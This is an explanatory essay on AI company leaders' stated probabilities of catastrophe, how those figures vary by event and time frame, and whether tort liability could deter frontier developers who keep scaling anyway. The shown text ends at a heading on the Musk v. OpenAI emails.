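# Why AI company leaders who put odds on catastrophe keep building, and what that implies about liability

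## The puzzle and the argument about liability

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that AI has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction, yet their companies keep building more capable systems. This matters for the debate over legal liability, in which some lawyers and policy researchers want AI companies to pay for more of the harm their systems cause. They argue that a company that expects to pay will take more care. A skeptic can reply that the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to stop someone who already fears the end of the world and builds anyway.

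The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. Their central activity is scaling, which means training ever more capable models with more computing power, more data and research that AI systems increasingly do themselves.

In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, who runs the news outlet Axios, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on stage for his p(doom), slang for a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of "really, really well." Other AI leaders have voiced similar concerns. Musk has named figures as high as 20%, and *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an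 online essay, collects warnings from founders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Fourteen months later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

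Amodei (2026) gave his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also rejected the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the builders' choices change the odds. So he presumably doesn't consider his 25% estimate fixed. It is still a high number, and Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January.

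### Tort liability and the limit on what a company can pay

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm one has wrongfully or dangerously caused others. The injured person enforces it with a civil lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing wrongdoers. The dispute about AI leaders is almost entirely about deterrence.

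Most accident claims rest on negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury, as when a driver hits someone while looking at a phone. Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. This rule applies, for example, to someone who injures a passerby while blasting rock with dynamite. Lawyers disagree about which standard should govern AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Negligence is therefore the likely starting point, and "added" liability means anything that makes a developer pay more often, or pay more, than it would under negligence.

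A plaintiff who wins collects compensatory damages, which make up for the loss. Someone who negligently does $3,000 of damage to a neighbor's property owes the neighbor $3,000. In exceptional cases a court adds punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct and discourage others from repeating it. The Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and observed that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process.

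Before any accident happens, a company can weigh its expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay damages multiplied by the amount. If a developer thinks a new model carries a 1% chance of a $500 million judgment, its expected liability is $5 million. A safeguard that halves the chance saves it $2.5 million in expectation, so a developer that looks only at its own costs will buy the safeguard at $2 million and refuse it at $3 million. Liability can influence this decision without any case going to trial. Gabriel Weil (2024) likewise argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the expectation of having to pay shapes a company's decisions more than the awards themselves do.

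The calculation goes wrong when the harm is larger than the company's payable damages, the most it could pay after a judgment from its assets and insurance. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because it loses $30,000 either way. In his model, a party spends x on care and then has a probability p(x) of causing a loss L. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral, uninsured party that is strictly liable and has assets y smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)y, so it takes too little care, or none if y is small enough.

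Shavell also argued that a judgment-proof party may take up a dangerous activity it ought to leave alone, a point that bears more directly on scaling. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because it can't lose more than $100 million itself.

The gap between expected harm and expected liability can be very wide for AI. Weil imagines a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), its expected liability is $100 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. Its expected liability would be the same if the catastrophe were ten times worse. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues for regulation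 alongside lawsuits because damages give a company no financial reason to guard against harms beyond its own capitalization.

### The irrelevance argument

The judgment-proof problem arises because damages are small next to the harm. The skeptic's reply about AI leaders compares damages with something else, namely what the person making the decision already expects to lose. In steps, it goes like this:

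1. The leaders of frontier developers believe the odds of catastrophe that they state.
2. The loss they fear exceeds any payable damages.
3. That fear already bears on their decisions, and they scale anyway.
4. A cost smaller than one that failed to change a decision will not change it.

Therefore added expected liability would not register with these leaders, and their companies would go on scaling as before.

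This may be called the irrelevance argument. The numbered version is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the whole argument. The closest thing to it is a question Daniel Filan asked Weil on his podcast, AXRP, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Weil's case for liability assumes that developers understand the danger but lack a sufficient reason to avoid it. Filan wondered whether that was the right picture, given that the worst outcomes are already "quite bad for the companies involved." If a developer risks disaster anyway, the problem might be irrationality, which greater liability would not obviously fix. Filan did not say that liability would have no effect.

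Each premise is somewhat plausible. The argument needs premise 1 because a chief executive who said 25% for effect, and privately thinks the danger negligible, has no great fear that could outweigh the fear of damages. Premise 2 seems nearly obvious if the feared event is extinction, since a founder whose company goes bankrupt is still alive and probably rich. But the argument treats the founder's fear as if it were the company's, even though the founder would die in the catastrophe and the company would pay the judgment. A decision also depends on the size of a loss multiplied by its likelihood, so the catastrophe must remain the larger loss after that multiplication. It presumably does at odds of one in four, but this is far less clear for a single model that its developer thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction.

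The delay at Anthropic is some evidence for the first half of premise 3. Amodei said he put the training off because he wanted better security and better alignment (the match between a model's behavior and what people intend) first, and he denied that any incident had forced the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage and quotes his reason for calling six weeks substantial, which is that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A worry about safety seems to have changed at least one training schedule. The company has not given up scaling, so the second half of the premise also holds in this case. Still, a decision that can shift by six weeks is not a simple yes or no, and "they scale anyway" leaves out how fast they scale and with what precautions.

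The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which has intuitive appeal. A climber who sets out for a summit knowing that one climber in twenty dies there will not turn back at the trailhead over a $50 permit. But liability would add to the leaders' fear rather than replace it, so the premise has to hold for a small deterrent added to a large one.

If the argument is sound, it poses a harder problem for liability than Shavell's does. Remedies for judgment-proof companies, such as compulsory insurance or Weil's plan to charge developers in small accidents for the large ones they risked, raise the amount a company expects to pay. That does not help if no amount of money would much influence someone who has already accepted a sizable chance of everyone's death.

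The irrelevance argument holds that liability won't restrain developers who believe in the danger. It also differs from a more familiar doubt about liability, which concerns developers who fear too little. Van der Merwe and his coauthors warn of something like a winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. The threat of damages affects a company according to its own estimate of the risk, so the developers that push ahead hardest may be those that most underrate the danger of their models. Weil acknowledged a version of this worry to Filan. He expected people who take extinction risk seriously, at Anthropic for instance, to have even more incentive to be cautious under his scheme, and was more concerned about developers who dismiss the danger.

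### The opposite inference

One can also read the same conduct as a reason for more liability. Perhaps leaders race despite their fear because most of the harm would fall on people outside their companies. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates it pay. Weil describes catastrophic AI risk in these terms, and the leaders' warnings support his case. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argues that the law should make their companies treat such risks as threats to the "bottom line."

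An example Weil gave Filan shows how wide the gap could be. A developer has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure Filan said American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million risk of losing them all therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, of which the chief executive's own life accounts for $10. The expected gain is $50 billion, so the bet is bad for the world even without counting future generations.

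AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), by the researcher Katja Grace, describes a case closer to the choice inside a frontier developer. Someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their own career. Protecting against a 1% chance of losing that future is therefore worth less to them than a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would be a huge blow to it. So they deploy, and the choice doesn't suggest that their fear was fake.

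On this reading, premise 3 is only partly true. The leader's fear does affect the decision, but only in proportion to the leader's own stake in the outcome. Added liability would make the developer take into account some of the harm to others, but not all of it, because the limit in Shavell's model applies here too. A lawsuit after the harm can't shift more of the loss onto the developer than the developer can pay, and no one would be alive to sue after an extinction.

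Filan doubted that one in a million was the number to use, since many people put the chance of doom above 10%. At odds like those, even a wholly selfish leader would have a strong reason to worry about dying, so it is harder to explain the racing by saying that the harm would fall on others. Weil asked whether he meant a 10% chance from a specific system, and Filan said he might instead mean from AI development in general. This matters for liability because a plaintiff has to sue over what a specific system did, and the 25% that Amodei gave VandeHei was an answer about the future of AI.

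## What the leaders have said, and what their numbers refer to

Most AI leaders who warn of catastrophe don't give odds. Among the chief executives of the big frontier developers, only Amodei and Musk seem to have named a percentage in public. The others have declined to give one or have only called the risk high or low. So the first premise of the irrelevance argument, that the leaders believe the odds they state, covers two people's percentages and a larger number of warnings without percentages.

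### Where the figures come from

At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in 2024, Musk put the risk of AI ending humanity at "about 10% or 20% or something like that." The quote is from TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, which took it from Business Insider. In October of that year, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported the same range from an investment conference in Riyadh, this time for the chance that AI "goes bad."

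In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded Musk that he had once given a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, and asked whether he had changed his view. According to the interview transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he answered that there was still some risk and that "It's not zero." When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He did not repeat the figure either time, but CEOInterviews.AI, which publishes the transcript, states in its summary that he maintained it. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, also presents the figure as the assessment Musk offered that day.

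Amodei's 25% is better documented, because he said it on stage to a journalist whose outlet published it. An older range of 10% to 25% is also attributed to him. It probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, a podcast interview with a segment on the "Probability of AI Catastrophe." Journalists have since presented both figures as odds of extinction. A 2025 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series described the range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species." Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, explained the future that might go really badly as "our existence." Neither phrase is Amodei's, though he may well have meant extinction.

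Altman's best-known line is that AI will "probably, most likely" bring about the end of the world. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks and records what company leaders say about them, dates the remark to 2015. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, gives the second half, which is that in the meantime "there’ll be great companies." With that ending it sounds more like a joke than a forecast. Altman's tone later became milder. In 2023 he was still talking about "lights out for all of us," but in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable."

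### Leaders who decline to give a number

On July 30, 2026, a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" and would not give even a range. He said anyone with an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or predicting the future.

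Six weeks later Altman sounded more alarmed. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he described two ways AI "could go very badly." People could lose control of it, or a single person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that around the same time he told Fortune that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if OpenAI had to stop. These remarks are consistent with his July estimate of "very low," since a person can insist on avoiding something he thinks improbable. But a reader who saw only the September statements would probably guess a much higher figure than one who saw only the July statement.

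Hassabis objects to the numbers in principle. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he has no p(doom) because a figure would imply "a level of precision that is not there," but he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Lila Ibrahim, another senior executive at Google DeepMind, told Royle much the same thing a year later. Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, also gave no figure when Fridman asked him in June 2025, though he called the underlying risk "pretty high" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

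Some leaders who avoid percentages have signed warnings. The best known, which Weil cites, is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints the text, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Besides Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, the signers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and two co-founders of Musk's AI company. The statement names extinction as the risk but gives no odds, so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could have signed it without exaggerating, given what is at stake.

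Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a narrower letter in June 2026 with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who co-founded DeepMind, and Alexandr Wang of Meta. They warned that AI could help someone make a biological weapon and called for more safeguards, according to a 2026 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series.

Amodei has also issued warnings without odds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a 38-page essay, published that January, in which he warned of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. In September he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

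### The record, 2011 to 2026

"Second-hand" marks words or figures that survive here only in someone else's later account.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Words or figure | Event | Horizon and condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg, interview | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI; if the AI is "badly done" | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, interview excerpt |
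| 2014 | Musk | Humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Not specified | None | Future of Life Institute, second-hand |
| 2015 | Altman | AI will "probably, most likely" do it | "the end of the world" | None | Future of Life Institute, second-hand |
| 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and others, signed statement | A "global priority"; no odds | Extinction | None | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, text |
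| July 2023 | Amodei, to U.S. senators | AI could make it possible; no odds | Creation of bioweapons | Two to three years | Future of Life Institute, second-hand |
| Sept. 2023 | Musk, to U.S. senators | A chance "above zero" | AI "will kill us all" | None | Future of Life Institute, second-hand |
| Probably 2023 | Amodei, podcast | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe; exact words uncertain | None reported | Axios, second-hand |
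| 2024 | Musk, Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20%" | The end of humanity | None reported | TweakTown, second-hand |
| 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, podcast | Worries more about this than about AI deceiving people; no odds | An "untrustworthy actor" with very strong AI | None | Future of Life Institute, second-hand |
| Oct. 2024 | Musk, Riyadh | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None reported | Quiroz-Gutierrez, press report |
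| June 2025 | Pichai, podcast | "actually pretty high" | AI destroys civilization | No date; expects people to unite against the danger | Lex Fridman Podcast, transcript |
| July 2025 | Hassabis, podcast | "definitely non-zero" | Civilization destroys itself | None | Lex Fridman Podcast, transcript |
| Sept. 2025 | Amodei, Axios event | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios, host's report |
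| Jan. 2026 | Amodei, essay | "real danger"; no odds | Civilization-level damage | Imminent; if nobody intervenes well and fast | Axios, press report |
| June 2026 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, Wang, open letter | A warning; no odds | AI-derived bioweapons | None reported | Axios, press report |
| July 23, 2026 | Musk, The Economist | "It's not zero" | Robots wipe out humanity | Interviewer later suggested ten years | *Elon Musk on AI*, transcript |
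| July 30, 2026 | Altman, Capitol Hill | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None | TMZ, reporter's account |
| Sept. 2026 | Altman, post on X | Must avoid both; no odds | Loss of control; concentrated power | None | Scribner, press report |
| Nov. 2026 | Amodei, essay | Risks could be "very small" | Misuse; loss of control | If developers and governments choose well | Amodei, own text |

Legg's 2011 answer is the only one that gives odds and specifies an event, a time frame and a condition. But it is nearly useless as a forecast, because the odds range from 5% to 50%, and Legg added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

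### How researchers answer

Amodei and Musk are not outliers in their field. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of NeurIPS and ICML, two large academic AI conferences. Of those who answered, 48% saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)." The other 52% put the chance below 10%.

A more recent study, by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, covered a milder catastrophe and a nearer date. In it, 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. According to Axios, they gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. Those figures assume some effort to reduce the risks. Without it, the estimates exceed 20%.

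### Which event

The 2026 study defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, so an outcome can meet this definition and still be far from the end of civilization. The study's 12% and Amodei's 25% are therefore odds of quite different things.

One person's estimate can vary widely depending on which event it refers to. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him as giving a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. The 26-point difference presumably covers futures in which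 most people survive but lose something they can't get back, such as control over their own governments.

Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," and extinction could make up most of that or a small part. VandeHei had asked for his p(doom), which Axios explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase could cover much more. His odds for the bad and good outcomes add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is merely disappointing. Perhaps he counts every serious failure as really bad, or perhaps he was drawing a rough contrast on stage and didn't mean to cover every possibility.

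Leaders disagree about whether losing control of AI would be a disaster. Altman considers it one of the two outcomes to avoid at all costs. Musk told Minton Beddoes that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years, but in the same interview he called "an age of amazing abundance" the most likely future. His p(doom) would therefore be well above 50% if doom included loss of control, but something like his old 10% to 20% if it meant only extinction.

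Interviewers add to the confusion by wording the question differently. Fridman asked Pichai for the probability that superhuman AI destroys human civilization. A few weeks later he asked Hassabis for the probability that human civilization "destroys itself," without mentioning AI. Hassabis took it as a question about AI, but someone else could have included nuclear war in the answer.

### By when

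A probability means little without a deadline, and most of the leaders' statements have none. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more precise than his chief executive. In September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade." *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticizes people's trust in such numbers. It quotes Hubinger's post and then restates it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030," which shortens ten years to about four.

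The same percentage can refer to different events and periods. Royle reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the odds of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. A 20% risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.7% a year. According to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), Christiano told an audience in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI would leave them dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage within one year. His estimate covers more outcomes than extinction, but it is about 27 times the yearly risk implied by the top of Hinton's range.

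Companies decide on training runs over months, and liability insurance usually covers one year at a time. A chief executive who expects the danger to come in the 2040s can honestly put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still treat this year's model as safe.

### Whether the odds assume that people act

Pichai's remark that the risk is "actually pretty high," which the press often quotes, was part of an optimistic argument. He told Fridman that if p(doom) really is high, then at some point all of humanity will agree on preventing the disaster, and that agreement will bring the risk down. He called this a "self-modulating aspect."

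Pichai's exact wording is uncertain because Fridman's transcript gives the sentence in two forms. The main text has "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high," while the highlights at the top have "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high," which is nearly the opposite. The main text is probably closer to what he meant, since he goes on to say he has a lot of faith in humanity to rise to the moment, which would be an odd thing to add about a small risk. On that reading, though, he was describing the risk before anyone responds to it, and he gave no estimate of what would remain afterward.

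Christiano said in November that the odds of an AI takeover are "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. His 20% for the next year was an "overall" figure, so it presumably allows for the chance that they take more care. In September, he had said that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, but he gave no odds (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

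The condition matters for a debate about law because liability is one way people could respond. Odds given on the assumption that nobody acts show how much danger there is for new rules to prevent. Odds that already include the laws the speaker expects are lower. Amodei's 25% could be either kind, and a reader who mistakes the second kind for the first will underestimate the danger of doing nothing.

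### Estimate or guess

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates probabilities like these is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes this just after giving Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that he said in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. The difference between the two estimates supports his point. Shendruk goes further, complaining that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific when there is no data behind it. Hassabis has a similar objection but still calls the danger sobering.

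Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent, so giving such a number doesn't necessarily mean the speaker thinks the danger is small. Someone that uncertain can't rule out disaster, but also can't defend 10% over 5% or 30%. That is still alarming, but it is less useful for decisions that depend on small differences. A developer deciding whether to pay $2 million for a safeguard needs to know roughly how much it reduces the chance of harm, which can't be worked out from a gut feeling about the fate of the species.

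This somewhat weakens the irrelevance argument, which treats the leader's fear as large and fixed, and damages as small by comparison. If the number is a guess that could shift by a factor of three after a bad week, its effect on decisions is also uncertain. A predictable bill for damages might affect a budget more than a vague fear of something much worse. Whether leaders mean what they say is a separate question.

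### World-level and system-level risk

World-level risk is the chance that AI development as a whole, by anyone, ends in catastrophe. System-level risk is the chance that a specific model from one company causes a catastrophe. Every percentage that Amodei and Musk have given refers to world-level risk. None of the statements in the record includes odds for a named model.

Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is 20%. Five developers each release four models a year, making 200 models, and any catastrophe comes from one of them. If every model is equally dangerous and the risks are independent, each has a probability p of causing the catastrophe, where 1 − (1 − p)^200 = 0.20, so p is about 0.11%, or roughly one in 900. A developer who accepts the 20% estimate can therefore still be about 99.9% confident that its next model won't cause a catastrophe.

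Equal danger is unrealistic, since the later models would be far more capable. Suppose each of the first 180 models carries a risk of one in a million, and each of the last 20 carries a risk of 1.1%. The total risk is still about 20%. For the first nine years, a chief executive could correctly give the risk for the whole decade as 20% in every interview and the risk from a new model as one in a million in every internal review. If a developer can pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability for catastrophe is $50,000 for each early model and about $550 million for each late one. The threat of damages would hardly matter for most of the decade and then matter a great deal, if the developer could tell when the dangerous models had arrived.

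These calculations leave out that a model can raise the world-level risk without causing a catastrophe itself. Its revenue might pay for a more dangerous successor, or its release might push rivals to hurry. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being the leading company "also accelerates the field." A harmless product could therefore contribute to a disaster that a competitor's model causes years later. It is hard to see how a victim of that disaster could sue the first company.

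A developer is responsible for its model's system-level risk even if the world as a whole becomes safer. A company could sincerely believe that it lowers the world-level risk by setting a good example, and still release a model with a dangerous flaw. Its good influence on the industry would be no defense against a claim by people injured by the flaw.

### Amodei's objection to the dice

Amodei's rejection of the dice comparison makes the 25% harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, some people imagined building it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice." He writes that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and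 whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. The risk can never be zero, but he thinks the right choices can make it very small.

This doesn't contradict a 25% estimate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if developers and governments choose well and 48% if they choose badly, and that each is equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 48% = 25%. With these invented numbers, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that people will choose badly. Someone who quotes only the 25% leaves out how much the risk depends on those choices, which is the most useful part of the estimate.

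Some of Amodei's harshest critics make almost the same complaint. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* calls a single p(doom) "defeatist" and prefers separate probabilities for different responses by society. Someone might give a high figure because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, or because they think people could but won't. The book's website favors shutting down the whole field over odds as low as 5%, while Amodei plans to keep building, so people can evidently agree on how to state the risk and still disagree about what to do.

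Amodei's objection is also less reassuring for any one company than for the industry. Anthropic controls its own safeguards, but not its competitors' safeguards or the laws governments pass, so from its position those are much like chance. A developer controls the part of the system-level risk that depends on its own precautions, and a negligence claim concerns that part. The court would consider how dangerous the model was without a given safeguard, how dangerous it would have been with it, and what the safeguard cost. Neither 2% nor 48% measures any of these, because each is a figure for the whole world.

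### Which of these harms someone could sue over

The 2023 statement is about extinction, which tort law can't address once it has happened, because nobody would be left to sue. After a permanent AI takeover, victims might still be alive, but if a court could still force the AI's developer to pay, that would suggest people hadn't really lost control. Christiano puts 46% on an irreversibly ruined future, and tort law can't address much of that either, because most of the people harmed would not have been born yet.

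Altman's second fear, concentrated power, also worries Zuckerberg. Tort law is poorly suited to it, even if the courts survive. Someone living under an AI-assisted dictator has been terribly wronged, but mostly not through the kind of injury to body or property for which a company pays damages. Constitutional and competition law are more natural defenses, if they work in time.

If AI caused mass death short of extinction, survivors and the families of the dead could sue, and ordinary law already recognizes their losses. The 2026 study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage describes such an event. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" might too, depending on what he meant. But even a high estimate of the worldwide risk wouldn't help plaintiffs tie the harm to a specific model, just as a national figure for road deaths doesn't show who ran over a particular pedestrian.

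Of the catastrophes the leaders fear, a man-made pandemic is the most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Axios reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists ask in private say their worst fear is a deadly pathogen that someone creates with the help of an advanced model. Such an attack could kill millions and still leave plenty of plaintiffs and working courts. The developer would argue that the attacker caused the deaths, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the developer's model gave help the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. That could be very hard if the attacker had used an open model, which anyone can copy and modify in private.

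## Whether the leaders mean what they say

Many people assume that AI company leaders' warnings about extinction are a sales pitch. If those people are right, the irrelevance argument fails because premise 1, that the leaders believe the odds they state, is false.

People usually explain the warnings in one of five ways, and each gives an outsider different things to look for.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were true |
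|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Warnings that began before there was anything to sell, that match what the person says in private, and that lead to some sacrifices |
| Advertising the product's power | Warnings that grow louder before a launch or a share sale, and that other sellers of AI copy |
| Seeking rules that burden rivals | Support for rules the speaker's company already meets, and opposition to rules that would bind it |
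| Recruiting worried researchers | Warnings and pledges that appeal to researchers, and pledges that weaken once the researchers have joined |
| Belief kept apart from decisions | The same warnings in private as in public, but budgets and schedules like those of a company without the fear |

An investor may hear a warning that AI could overpower humanity only as a claim that the system is extremely capable, although companies don't normally advertise that a product may kill the customer. Warnings could also lead to rules that favor large companies. A licensing requirement that costs $50 million a year would be a minor expense for a company worth a trillion dollars but would put a startup out of business. The last explanation is that leaders believe their warnings and keep building anyway, which is as ordinary as a smoker believing the warning on the packet and continuing to smoke.

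Several of these can be true of one person. A frightened founder can also notice that fear attracts good researchers.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. The listener learns little if the speaker would gain from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as when a job applicant says she works hard. A costly signal is an act that shows a belief is sincere because someone who lacked the belief would not find it worthwhile.

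Suppose an AI company that pauses loses C in sales but gains R from looking cautious, perhaps because nervous customers sign up. A company that really fears its next model also gains V, the value it puts on the extra safety. It will pause if C is less than R + V, while a company that is only pretending will pause if C is less than R. So a pause distinguishes the two only when R < C < R + V. If R is $1 billion and V is $4 billion, a pause that costs $3 billion is convincing, but one that costs $500 million isn't, because a pretender would pay that too. Even a sincere company wouldn't pause at a cost of $20 billion, so a refusal to stop altogether doesn't prove that anyone is lying.

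Nobody outside a company knows these amounts, so in practice an act only shifts the odds that a leader is sincere. The odds after the act equal the odds before it multiplied by P(act | sincere) / P(act | insincere). That ratio is close to 1 for statements that commit a leader to nothing, so they barely change the odds.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

Some leaders warned about AI's risks or worked on them before co-founding their AI companies, which weakens the advertising explanation. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, before he had co-founded an AI company. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, before OpenAI was founded at the end of that year. Amodei says his work on AI's risks began in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

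David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory that these warnings are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false," because people in the field had these worries decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. The companies didn't invent the worry, since it predates them, but a chief executive could still have adopted it because it was useful.

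Altman, Musk and Amodei had at least heard the case against building. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed and told them that starting it would probably increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against his push to scale up AI systems before he joined OpenAI.

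Altman has told different audiences different things. In testimony to the Senate in May 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as concerns, but left out the threat to human existence that he had written about in 2015. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The omission would be surprising from someone who used fear of extinction to sell a product or win regulation, but also from someone preoccupied with extinction.

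### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

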